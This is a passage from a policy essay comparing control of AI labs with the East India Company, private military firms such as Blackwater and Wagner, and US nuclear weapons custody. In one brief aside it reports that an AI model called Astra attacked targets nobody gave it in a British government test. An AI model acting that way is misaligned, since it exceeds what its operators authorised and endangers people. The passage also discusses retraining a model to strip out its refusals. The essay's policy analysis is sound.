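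Burke refused to argue that merchants are unfit to govern, saying he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen and statesmen with the minds of peddlers. He set four conditions for taking the government of India away from the Company: the matter had to be important, and the abuse had to be great, habitual, and impossible for the Company to cure as it was then constituted. He thought the evidence met all four. In one of his examples, the Company sold the Rohillas, a people of northern India, to a neighboring ruler for £400,000 and supplied a brigade to help conquer them. His modern editor warns that historians have disputed the facts behind many of his charges.

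The legitimacy case against the labs does not depend on Burke's conditions, because it disqualifies companies before they have abused their power. One reason not to require those conditions is that waiting for habitual abuse makes sense only if the company will still be weak enough to remove afterward. Parliament could wait because it still had the power to remove the East India Company, which Bengal did not.

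Burke said Parliament's own authority was as much a trust as the Company's, and that how Parliament used the power it took back would show whether it had been right to take it.

### The patronage reply

Fox's opponents were less worried about the Company than about who would get its power. William Pulteney made this case most fully in *The Effects to be Expected from the East India Bill*. He accepted that honest people could disagree about the charter, and he saw no difficulty in taking political authority from the Company while letting it keep the trade. But he objected that the bill would endanger the constitution.

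Whoever ran the Company could hand out jobs, contracts and favors in both Britain and India. Pulteney reported estimates that this patronage was worth two or three million pounds a year. Twenty-four directors, elected by shareholders from various factions, shared it. They had no common ambition to govern Britain, so they spread their favors widely. Fox's bill would have given all the patronage to seven men from one party, for four years at a time, and neither the king nor the voters could have removed them. Pulteney expected that party to use the patronage to win the next election and then renew the bill. He also thought abuses in India would continue because nobody would dare complain about the ministers' favorites.

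Pulteney based this on a theory of why Parliament defended liberty. Its members had no lasting executive power, so they shared the public's interest in restraining whoever held it. If a faction in Parliament acquired such power permanently, its interest would diverge from the public's. Pulteney said this would happen whatever the men's characters, much as Pettit thinks a decent ruler can still dominate people.

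Burke answered that the commissioners would have the security of judges, that either House could remove them, and that the king would fill later vacancies. He thought the existing system was the corrupt one, because ministers could gain influence by protecting officials who came home rich and guilty. He added that if Britain could not govern India well without governing itself badly, the two countries should separate, because Indians should not suffer for the sake of the British constitution.

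That last point is powerful, but Burke's defense of the commissioners is not. All seven supported the governing coalition, and when critics complained, he asked whether a minister should appoint his enemies. Pulteney had found a real defect in the bill, though it did not show that the Company should keep its power. Similarly, today's worry that a government AI project would give one president too much power is an objection to a badly designed transfer, and a different design may avoid the problem.

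### From supervision to takeover

The Commons passed the bill. George III privately let his opposition be known, the Lords defeated the bill, and he dismissed the government. The India Act of 1784, introduced by the new prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, dealt with much of Pulteney's objection. It created a Board of Control, on which ministers sat. They could direct the Company's civil, military and revenue policy, but the directors still appointed its staff and so kept most of the patronage.

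| Act | What came before it | What Parliament moved | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | Famine and near-bankruptcy | Choice of the first governor-general and council; some judicial power; access to reports | Its army, trade, most appointments and most decisions |
| Pitt's India Act, 1784 | More debt and evidence of misrule | Final say over war, government and revenue | Its army, trade and most appointments |
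| Charter Act, 1813 | War debts and pressure from excluded merchants | The monopoly on most trade with India; express recognition of Crown sovereignty | Its army, administration and the China trade |
| Charter Act, 1833 | Pressure to open the China trade | All commercial business; territory now held in trust for the Crown | Its army and administration |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | The rebellion of 1857 | Territory, army and administration | A nominal existence until 1874 |

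The acts of 1773, 1784 and 1858 each followed a serious failure, while those of 1813 and 1833 were due more to the expiry of the Company's privileges. These lasted twenty years at a time, so the Company had to return to Parliament and bargain for renewal, and free traders used the occasion to press their case. Expiry dates let the state take powers away without first having to prove that something had gone badly wrong. An AI lab has no charter that expires, so it faces no such renewal unless a government requires it to get a license.

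Under government supervision, ministers could give the Company's army its orders from 1784, long before the state took over the army itself. Until then, the Company still owned, paid and physically held it. Some people want a similar arrangement for AI, with private developers under binding public direction.

Pitt's Act declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's honor and policy, but it did not stop the conquests. On Burke's and Dalrymple's figures, the Company's army more than tripled over the next twenty years. Governors-general fought large wars on their own judgment, partly because a letter to London and its reply could take a year. This lends some support to Aschenbrenner's objection to regulation, that events will outrun the regulators. However, ministers did not always want to stop a successful war, and letters would have taken just as long under public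 ownership.

Macaulay defended the Company in 1833, although he found it strange. He wanted India to have a governing body that neither the ministry nor the opposition could use as a tool, a concern Pulteney had raised fifty years earlier. In 1853 Parliament opened the Company's civil service to competitive examination. Many of the best posts could no longer be given out as patronage, which made a government takeover less dangerous to the constitution.

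The takeover came after the Company's soldiers rebelled. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* reports that the Company's Indian infantry had almost entirely European officers, and it links the Bengal Army's role in the revolt to the solidarity of its high-caste recruits. The Company had become powerful through its army, and no other body in India could bring down its rule by refusing to obey.

### What the transfer did for Indians

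The Crown's government promised religious toleration and said that Indians could compete for public office. It also ended the odd arrangement in which a company that no longer traded governed a subcontinent. But the profit motive had already lost much of its influence in 1833, when the Company stopped trading and its shareholders began to receive a fixed dividend from Indian taxes. Parliament left Indian taxpayers to pay that dividend and the Company's debts.

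Dalrymple says that India's economic exploitation "continued much as before" under Crown rule. A famine in the late 1870s killed more than five million people. Indians had no vote for the Parliament that now governed them, just as they had held few of the shares that carried a vote for the Company's directors.

Burke's theory had the same gap. Indians were the beneficiaries of the trust, but only Parliament could enforce it, and Parliament answered to voters in Britain. Transferring power over India to the Crown made that power more legitimate to the British public but hardly more legitimate to Indians. If an American government controlled superintelligence, everyone outside the United States would be in a similar position. This limits what "democratic control" can justify, though it doesn't favor leaving the power with a company, which answers to even fewer people.

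### Comparisons with AI companies

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, draws the parallel with AI labs in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). He describes the Company as both a corporation and a sovereign, with some 260,000 soldiers, "answerable only to its shareholders". Dalrymple says much the same about its accountability. That fits the 1760s fairly well, but the army was nowhere near that size until after 1784, when ministers could overrule the directors on any question of war. At its strongest, the Company was heavily supervised and still did a great deal of harm. This makes it a worse precedent for people who would rely on regulating AI labs than the unsupervised company Mukunda describes.

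Both writers make a stronger case about political influence. Dalrymple says about 40 percent of members of Parliament owned Company shares. Mukunda says that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the Commons held its stock or drew its pay. On either figure, many of the people regulating the Company stood to lose money from strict regulation. Mukunda's example from the AI industry is a Democratic congressional primary in New York in which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the money did not buy that result, though Mukunda thinks other politicians will have noticed the sum. Campaign spending is also a weaker tie than share ownership, because a politician can win without it.

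Dalrymple's economic comparison is less useful. He sets Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion beside Germany's annual output, but the price of a company can't be meaningfully compared with a country's production in a year. Neither figure measures the ability to coerce. He accepts that today's technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory.

He concludes that states can control corporations, since Britain eventually took control of this one. Britain could do so because the Company was never stronger than the British state. In 1858 the directors objected to the takeover and petitioned Parliament, and when they lost, they handed over the army. The legitimacy argument concerns a company strong enough to refuse such a handover.

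## Private military companies: Blackwater and Wagner

The East India Company handed over its army when Parliament told it to. In June 2023 Russia's defense ministry tried to take over the Wagner Group, a private army fighting for Russia in Ukraine, and Wagner's owner responded by sending a column of troops toward Moscow. Private military companies very rarely turn on the governments they work for. Most guard diplomats, train soldiers or drive supply trucks for governments much stronger than they are. Critics complain mainly that nobody punishes these companies when they kill civilians, and the usual example is the American company Blackwater.

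### Blackwater and Nisour Square

Blackwater guarded American diplomats in Iraq under a contract with the State Department. On 16 September 2007, after a car bomb exploded in Baghdad, a convoy of its guards stopped in Nisour Square and several of them fired into the traffic. The Intercept (2014) counts 17 deaths, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019) counts 14. WTKR's *Jury finds ex-Blackwater contractors guilty in outrageous Nusoor Square shooting* (2014) gives both figures, reporting that 17 civilians died and that 14 of the killings were unjustified under the rules on deadly force for security contractors.

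Iraq could not prosecute the guards. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), which ran the country for the occupying powers, had revised its Order 17 on 27 June 2004, a day before it handed power to an Iraqi government. According to The Nation's *Order 17*, the order made contractors "immune from Iraqi legal processes" for acts under their contracts. If the contractor's own government certified that an act fell under the contract, Iraqi courts had to accept that.

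Human Rights Watch (2008) called the result a "legal vacuum", which was formally an overstatement. A Department of Defense (2004) summary says that contractors remained under the jurisdiction of the state that sent them, which could also waive their immunity. But it was unclear whether American law covered these guards. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets American courts try civilians for serious crimes they commit while working for the armed forces abroad. Congress extended it in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission. The guards' lawyers argued that protecting diplomats was the State Department's mission. Prosecutors answered that the guards freed soldiers who would otherwise have had to protect the diplomats. An appeals court accepted the prosecutors' reading in 2017, ten years after the shootings.

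The rest of the case was just as slow. *Former Blackwater Guard Found Guilty of Murder for Role in Nisour Square* (2018) reports that prosecutors charged five guards in 2008, but a judge dismissed the charges because the Justice Department had mishandled evidence and violated the defendants' rights. After an appeals court revived the case, a jury in 2014 convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three others of manslaughter. The 2017 ruling then threw out the three men's 30-year sentences and gave Slatten a new trial. That jury deadlocked in the summer of 2018, and prosecutors won a conviction at a third trial in December. A judge re-sentenced the other three in September 2019. On 22 December 2020, President Trump pardoned all four.

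The guards did go to prison, and people can cite this as evidence that private firms already answer to public law. But convicting them took seven years, and no court ever convicted the company over the shootings. It changed its name to Xe Services and later to Academi, as MPR News reported in *Blackwater guards found guilty in 2007 shootings in Iraq* (2014). The embassy also depended on the company. Iraq's government wanted Blackwater out at once, but the embassy stopped its convoys for only a few days and then put the guards back to work. This fits well with Cordelli's second argument, that a government that gives up a function loses the ability to oversee it.

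The pardons are harder to blame on privatization. An elected president used his constitutional power, and he had pardoned American soldiers in war-crimes cases the year before. If a president can pardon the people who fight for the government, holding them legally accountable depends partly on his willingness to do so, whether they are contractors or soldiers. The same would be true of a lab's staff who broke federal law on a president's behalf, and of the officials who replaced them.

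### Wagner and the mutiny of June 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts, built up Wagner from 2014. The Russian government denied any link to the group for years, according to the Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023). Three days after the mutiny, President Putin said that the state had fully funded Wagner. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reports the figures he gave for the year to May 2023, which were 70.4 billion rubles in pay and 15.9 billion in bonuses, together about $1 billion, and 110.2 billion for insurance. Prigozhin's company Concord earned a further 80 billion from catering contracts, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Reveals Russia Paid $1Bln to Wagner Group in Past Year* (2023).

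Putin had an obvious motive to present the mutineers as ungrateful employees, so the exact sums deserve some caution. But there is little doubt that Wagner depended on the Russian state. It used the Russian army's heavy equipment and aircraft, as Euromaidan Press notes in *Putin acknowledges that Russian state fully funded Wagner Group "private military company"* (2023). It also recruited tens of thousands of convicts for its assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, which was possible only because the state released them from prison.

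During that battle Prigozhin accused the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, of withholding ammunition from his men. On 10 June 2023 the ministry ordered all "volunteer" units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused, and Putin backed the ministry. On 23 June Prigozhin claimed that the army had attacked his camps. By the next morning his men had occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was driving north. It shot down several aircraft and turned back about 200 kilometers from Moscow.

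Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered the deal that stopped Wagner's mutiny. Janes (2023) reports that Prigozhin had to leave for Belarus, while his fighters could sign with Russia's Defense Ministry or move there too. Prosecutors dropped a mutiny charge that carried up to 20 years in prison, and Putin met Prigozhin in Moscow within days, according to OCCRP's *Kremlin Confirms Putin's Meeting with Exiled Rebel Prigozhin*. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023. The ministry collected Wagner's heavy weapons. Many Wagner fighters joined state forces, including the ministry's new Africa Corps, which took over much of Wagner's work in Africa.

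The Russian state had most of the means of controlling Wagner. It paid the men, supplied the weapons and could cut off the ammunition. But Prigozhin held the weapons, and his commanders obeyed him. Cutting off supplies takes weeks to disable an army, and his column nearly reached Moscow in a day. A government that funds a lab, or is its largest customer, would have the same problem if its only means of control was to stop paying.

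International law already distinguished between sponsoring an armed group and controlling it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that it would be responsible for their actions only if it had effective control of the operations in question.

Still, Wagner's mutiny is weaker evidence against private armies than it seems. It failed partly because the regular army did not join it. Regular armies have also overthrown far more governments than companies have, so putting soldiers on the state's payroll does not ensure that they obey. Russia lacked a chain of command that Wagner's officers accepted, and formal state ownership of the company would not have created one.

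### Which kinds of control change

In *The Market for Force* (2005), the political scientist Deborah Avant distinguishes three kinds of control over force. Functional control is about whether force effectively defends the state's interests, political control is about who decides when to use it, and social control is about whether its use fits the values of the surrounding society. Hiring a private company to provide force can strengthen one kind of control and weaken another.

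Blackwater's executives often pointed out that nobody under the company's protection had been killed. It succeeded at that task, but its guards also killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in 2007, a serious failure to keep armed force within the limits society accepts. Wagner captured Bakhmut for Russia in 2023 and then tried to dictate who ran the defense ministry.

Avant's most useful claim is that buying force shifts political control even when everything goes well. The executive gains at the legislature's expense because it can hire contractors with less debate than it needs to send troops. The company also gains because officials come to rely on its information and advice. Strong states have the most to lose, while a state that barely controls its own army may benefit. Bruce Benson notes in his review, also titled *The Market for Force*, that she directly examines only the consequences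 of privatization that concern control. Her account therefore doesn't settle whether contractors are worth the money.

### Pattison's moral case, and Sierra Leone

In *The Morality of Private War* (2014), the philosopher James Pattison looks for objections to private force that would remain even if better regulation fixed problems such as poor vetting. One is that fighting for money is worse than fighting because the cause is just, but he gives this only moderate weight because many soldiers also enlist for the pay. A more serious objection is that contractors help governments escape democratic control, since voters notice contractors' deaths less than soldiers' deaths. Pattison weighs such considerations alongside a force's effectiveness and concludes that private force is generally less legitimate than a volunteer army but can be justified in exceptional cases.

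His democratic objection applies to AI whether a private lab or the government owns it, because a government that fights with software has even fewer deaths to explain to voters than one that fights with contractors.

Defenders of contractors usually cite Sierra Leone as the exceptional case. In 1995 the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front, notorious for mutilating civilians, were close to the capital, and some government soldiers were looting alongside them. The government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company of apartheid-era veterans. With a few hundred men and some helicopters, the company drove the rebels back within weeks and retook the diamond fields. The country held elections in 1996. A peace agreement that November required the company to leave, and it left in early 1997, having charged roughly $35 million for 21 months. Soldiers overthrew the elected government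 that May and brought the rebels into power with them. The rebels' attack on the capital in January 1999 killed thousands of people, and the United Nations eventually sent about 17,000 peacekeepers.

This is a strong argument against an absolute ban. It compares Executive Outcomes with the actual alternative, as Volokh thinks one should, and that alternative was an army that preyed on its own citizens. The objections are valid but weaker: the government that signed the contract was an unelected junta, businessmen connected to the company obtained diamond concessions, and the security lasted only as long as the company stayed.

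The case gives less support to a company with decisive military power. By 1996 Executive Outcomes was probably stronger than the army of its client, Sierra Leone, so the government could not have forced it out. It left anyway, probably in part because a mercenary company that turns on a client will struggle to find another. On Pettit's account, the government was still at the company's mercy. Commercial pressure also restrains only a company that needs customers, and a company able to coerce any government might not need them.

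### The Montreux Document and "inherently governmental functions"

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began talks on private military companies in 2006. The talks produced the Montreux Document, which 17 states endorsed in September 2008, a year after Nisour Square. They included the United States, Iraq, Sierra Leone and Ukraine, but not Russia. The first part restates existing international law, under which a state keeps its obligations when it hires a company and may not hire one for tasks that the law of war reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. The second part recommends good practices for vetting, training and prosecution. The document creates no new binding duties. In a 2012 lecture, *The Market for Force*, Avant said that regulation had "some potential for modest improvements".

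The American rule is stricter. An "inherently governmental function" is one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House, defined the term for all agencies in *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The 2010 draft did not list combat, but the office added it after receiving more than 30,000 comments, most of them copies of one letter against excessive outsourcing. The final list includes the command of military forces, security work in direct support of combat, and the one-word entry "Combat". Contractors may still defend themselves and others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

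In August 2025 federal officials rewrote this part of the purchasing rules to make it more flexible, as the law firm Schwabe explains in *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24, and 44*. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, still forbids contracting out inherently governmental functions.

The policy might not have kept Blackwater out of Nisour Square. It reserves security work for officials when the work has "significant potential" to turn into combat, but it leaves that judgment to the responsible official, who in Baghdad would have worked for the department that needed the guards. The policy also says nobody can enforce it in court.

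### Applying the combat rule to AI

The procurement office wrote its policy about people, and it fits AI-run operations unevenly.

| Operation | Does the policy reserve it for officials? |
|---|---|
| Lab employees direct a model's attacks under a contract | Yes, this is combat by a contractor |
| Soldiers run a model on government servers | No, the company has only supplied a tool |
| A model on the lab's servers picks targets and an officer approves each one | Only if the approval is a formality |
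| A model on the lab's servers attacks without separate approvals | Unclear, because the policy does not say whose act this is |
| The lab switches the model off during an operation | No, the policy limits what contractors do, not what they refuse to do |
| The lab uses the model for its own ends | No, the policy covers only work for the government |

Approval by an officer is probably the most realistic arrangement. The office lets contractors develop options if an official can override them, but not if their work is so close to final that it effectively preempts the official's decision. It also tells agencies to consider whether time pressure will prevent real oversight. An officer who approves a target every few seconds, with no independent way to check it, would fail this test. But agencies apply the test to themselves, and in a war they would have a strong incentive to be lenient.

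The policy does prepare for refusal in one respect, by requiring an agency to be able to continue functions critical to its mission with its own staff or another contractor if the first one defaults. This may be impossible when there are only a handful of frontier labs. Suppliers do sometimes refuse in wartime, as Ukraine found with Starlink.

Some commenters had proposed a test that suits AI better, which would reserve for the government any function that creates serious risks when outsiders perform it, because the government cannot control them well enough. The office rejected this test because it expected it to identify much the same functions and cause confusion. The office may have been right about guards and clerks. For AI, the main question is how well anyone can control the system, but even the rejected test covers only control over outsiders. It would not apply to soldiers running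 a model that attacks targets nobody gave it, as Astra did in the British government's test.

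## Nuclear weapons: private production under state custody

American purchasing rules reserve combat for officials, and nuclear law goes further by forbidding private possession of the weapons. Yet companies and universities have done most of the work of making American nuclear weapons since the Second World War. People who want the state to control advanced AI often cite the bomb as a precedent, and the comparison came up again in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The strength of that precedent depends on which jobs the companies did and which the government kept.

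### The companies behind the bomb

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, but contractors built and operated most of it. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Union Carbide ran one uranium enrichment plant and Kodak's subsidiary Tennessee Eastman ran another. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, the project had more than 5,000 Army employees and more than 50,000 contractor employees when the Army prepared to hand it to a civilian agency at the end of 1946.

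DuPont was a reluctant contractor. In the 1930s, when critics were calling arms makers "merchants of death", a Senate committee had investigated its profits from the First World War. At Hanford it worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, gave up any patents, and left in 1946, when General Electric replaced it. The government had paid for the plants and owned what they produced, so DuPont never had a bomb, or a claim to one, that the state would have had to take away.

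### Soldiers or civilians

After the war, hardly anyone in Washington proposed leaving the bomb with the contractors. TIME's *The Congress* reported that the main question for the senators working on the law was "who should do the guarding, civilians or the military?"

The Army helped draft the first proposal for controlling atomic energy after the war, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. The bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for it, and senior physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a revolt among the project's other scientists, who had tolerated military control of research during the war but would not accept it in peacetime. They particularly disliked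 the bill's penalty of ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. President Truman, who had first urged Congress to pass the bill quickly, withdrew his support.

Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill created a full-time civilian commission, which would also keep the finished weapons. Groves objected to that too. Truman backed an all-civilian commission in a letter to McMahon, writing that the government must be the only owner and producer of fissionable materials, the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode (Truman Library, 1946). He admitted that a state monopoly had drawbacks but thought it much more dangerous to let anyone else make or own these materials. The House voted to put one military representative on the commission but gave way to the Senate, and Truman signed the McMahon bill on 1 August 1946.

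So both sides assumed that companies should not hold the bomb, and they disagreed about which public officials should. McMahon's supporters thought that even an elected government would be wrong to leave the weapon to the army. Truman's stated reason for excluding companies was the danger to the nation. This argument is simpler than Cordelli's or Pettit's and doesn't depend on a theory of authorization.

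### What the 1946 Act kept for the state

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including any that a private researcher might make later. It had to compensate the researcher for that material and could let him keep it in his laboratory. The Commission also owned every plant able to make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could stay private, but no private applicant could receive enough material for a weapon. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract the work without permission.

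Congress controlled information about atomic weapons much as it controlled plutonium. "Restricted data" covered everything about making or using the weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. A private physicist's idea for a better bomb was secret from the moment he had it, even if no official had classified it, and he had to report it to the Commission within sixty days. The maximum penalty for passing restricted data with intent to injure the United States was death, if a jury recommended it. This was harsher than the ten-year sentences that had led scientists to defeat the May-Johnson bill.

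The rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created was hard to enforce against outsiders. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. This provision concerns custody, or physical access to the weapons, according to the entry *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in Alex Wellerstein's project The President and the Bomb. The Act does not cover who may order the weapons' use, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's power to launch them. Truman's administration feared that the military would use the weapons prematurely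 and left almost the whole stockpile with the Commission. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military acquired custody of nearly every weapon but still needed the president's authority to use one.

The civilian custody that McMahon had won therefore lasted little more than a decade, and the president came to decide on use, though no statute clearly assigned that decision to the president. Neither Congress nor a court has to approve a launch. This gives some support to the reply that state control concentrates power dangerously. The usual model of legitimate control over a decisive weapon effectively excludes companies, but it places few checks on the president at the moment of use.

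### What the 1954 Act opened

Eisenhower wanted American industry to develop nuclear power. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, licensed companies could own and run reactors. The government at first owned the fuel, but in 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of that too. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the 1964 law did not reduce the government's power to regulate the material.

State ownership mattered less than Truman had supposed. Once the government could license and inspect reactors and control the movement of fuel, it no longer needed to own the reactors or the fuel. This is some evidence against premise (5), the claim that only state ownership or operation can keep decisive power out of companies' hands. But the fuel in an ordinary power reactor cannot make a nuclear explosion without much further enrichment, so owning it did not give companies a weapon.

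Atomic weapons stayed closed to private ownership. The present ban, 42 U.S.C. 2122 (*Prohibitions governing atomic weapons*, 2019), forbids anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly "manufacture, produce, transfer, acquire, receive, possess, import, export, or use" an atomic weapon, or take part in developing one. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison. The ban exempts the government's own weapons program, including its contractors.

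### Government plants and private operators

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) describes eight main weapons sites: three laboratories, four production plants and the Nevada test site. The government owns all eight and contractors operate them, an arrangement called "government-owned, contractor-operated". The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, supervises the sites.

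This arrangement was improvised during the war, and it survived partly because people doubted that civil servants could do the science. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, describes a general assumption in 1947 that only universities and private institutions could provide the right climate for basic research. The case for leaving AI research in private labs is similar.

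The contractors are far easier to replace than an AI lab would be. After a competition in 2024, the government gave the contract for the Pantex plant in Texas to a new operator, and the buildings and plutonium stayed where they were. An operator that disliked government policy could decline to bid again, but it could not take the weapons.

Supervision has gone less well. About 2,000 federal employees oversee roughly 60,000 contractor workers, or one for every thirty, compared with about one for every ten in 1946. In 2014 a congressional advisory panel called the relationship between the agency and its contractors "dysfunctional". This is the loss of oversight that Cordelli predicts. However, the contractors' failures have mostly concerned costs and schedules. There is no public record of a contractor stealing a warhead or threatening to use one. The government has evidently kept enough competence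 to guard finished weapons, which is easier than judging whether a doubling in the cost of a new factory is justified.

### Does a company ever possess the weapon?

Aschenbrenner claims in Situational Awareness that companies never possess a finished nuclear weapon. The obvious place to check this is Pantex, where the warheads are assembled.

*About Pantex* (2024), a fact sheet from the plant's previous operator, Consolidated Nuclear Security, describes a site that "builds and delivers nuclear weapons". Its technicians assemble warheads, take them apart for inspection, replace old components and dismantle retired weapons. Since late 2024 they have worked for PanTeXas Deterrence, a private company that Pantex describes as a joint venture of a BWX Technologies subsidiary, Fluor, the security company SOC and the Texas A&M University System. The contract guards who protect the nuclear material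 at the site are also privately employed.

Aschenbrenner is closer to the truth in a legal sense. A Department of Defense (2000) manual defines custody as responsibility for controlling and moving weapons and for access to them. The operator has some of that responsibility inside the plant, but only on the government's behalf. It owns neither the warhead nor the building, and it cannot send a weapon anywhere. Federal agents drive the warheads to military bases in special trucks, and the armed forces keep each warhead for most of its service life.

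He should therefore say that no company may own an assembled weapon, or hold one except at a government site under government rules. This correction makes his own proposal look less unusual in one respect, since private staff already assemble a state's warheads and could run its most dangerous AI models in much the same way. But they would have to do so in a government building rather than on the labs' own servers.

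### How conventional arms differ

The arrangement for most weapons is looser. A company designs and builds the weapon, sells it to the state and gives up command of it on delivery. Boeing and the big shipyards own most of their factories, but Lockheed Martin assembles the F-35 fighter in a Fort Worth plant that the Air Force owns.

Even the nuclear arsenal relies on private contractors for everything except the warhead. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. Lockheed Martin now builds the Trident missile, which carries warheads from submarines. A warhead is of little use for coercing a distant rival without a missile or aircraft to deliver it, so the state has always bought part of its most decisive capability from ordinary defense contractors.

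A buyer still depends on the maker after delivery. The Pentagon did not acquire all the technical data it needs to maintain the F-35 itself, and it relies on Lockheed Martin for software and much of the repair work. If the company stopped cooperating, the aircraft would still fly at first, but the fleet would slowly become less usable. The government would have time to respond, and it could use emergency powers over industry to have its orders filled first.

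Eisenhower described a subtler kind of dependence in his farewell address of 17 January 1961. He said the United States had acquired a permanent arms industry, which it had not had before the Second World War, and warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". A company that has handed over every weapon it ever made can still affect which weapons the government buys and which threats it takes seriously. Eisenhower also warned that policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

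The weapons laboratories illustrate the second danger. In 1978 President Carter wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, who directed Los Alamos and Livermore as employees of the University of California, told him that the stockpile would not stay reliable without testing. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. They may have been right, but even with every warhead in state custody, Carter had few ways to check, because the people who understood the weapons best worked for the laboratories.

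### How much of this fits an AI model

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes private AI development as a departure from the way states treated nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Telecommunications is a doubtful example, because AT&T, a regulated private company, built most of the American telephone network. The contrast with nuclear weapons is real, as the five questions show.

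| Question | Nuclear warhead | F-35 fighter | AI model the lab hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | Contractors in government plants | Lockheed Martin and its suppliers | Lab |
| Who owns it? | State | State, after delivery | Lab |
| Who physically holds it? | Contractor's staff at a government site, then federal couriers, then the military | State, after delivery | Lab, or a cloud company it pays |
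| Who decides on its use? | President | President and commanders | Lab for its own purposes; officials for theirs, within the lab's terms |
| Who can refuse or disable it? | State | State, though the maker can withhold updates and parts | Lab |

Moving the model to government servers would not reproduce nuclear custody, because weights can be copied. Once a federal truck takes a warhead from Pantex, Pantex no longer has it, whereas a lab that gives the government its weights still has them. To get exclusive custody, the government would have to make the lab delete its copies and then find a way to verify that none were left.

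A reader's reply to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AI resembles nuclear weapons more than electricity or aircraft, because most of the difficulty lies in producing one very expensive component, the model weights, which a rival could steal. That is a good reason to guard weights as carefully as plutonium. But inspectors can detect missing plutonium by counting and weighing it, and a similar inventory of weights would not reveal that someone had copied them, because the original file stays in place.

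Data centers resemble the nuclear plants more closely than weights resemble plutonium. The largest ones are expensive, conspicuous and use a lot of electricity. Congress could place those above a certain size under regulation or government ownership and exempt smaller ones, as it did in 1946 for research facilities too small to make a bomb. The threshold would need constant revision, though, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, whereas physics fixes the minimum amount of plutonium needed for an explosion.

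Models also age much faster than warheads. Pantex finished its last wholly new weapon in 1991, and the United States has relied on refurbished old ones since. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, a government copy one year old could handle tasks only about a seventh as long as the newest models could. The state would therefore need regular deliveries of new models, and the lab could withhold the next one. This resembles the F-35 problem, except that the maker's leverage would grow over months instead of years.

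The government would also receive a model that the lab had already trained to refuse certain requests. A warhead's design doesn't depend on who the target is. Some warheads have a built-in system that can disable them, but the government decides whether to install it and who may use it. A government with an AI model's weights could retrain the model to remove refusals, which takes far less computing than training it from scratch. It would need skilled staff and probably a contract that allowed retraining. It would also have to trust the result, since nobody can yet examine a model's weights and list everything it will do, whereas an inspector can learn much more about a warhead by taking it apart.

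Civilian use is probably the hardest feature of AI to accommodate under state custody. The 1954 Act could open reactors to companies because reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and building an enrichment plant is slow and difficult. The same AI model can write software for a bank and attack the bank's computers. In the British test of Astra, the difference came partly from filters that OpenAI could switch off. A government could take control of unfiltered access and license companies to sell the filtered version. But the company would still have the unfiltered model on its servers, unless the government ran the civilian service too.

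Several nuclear rules could carry over with little change. Congress could require background checks on people with access to the most capable models, frequent inspections, and prompt reports of any discovery with serious military uses. The United States had a milder reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which made companies that trained large models share their safety results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes the order as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development. Secrecy from birth would be much harder to apply, because researchers around the world already know most of the relevant methods and use them for ordinary products.

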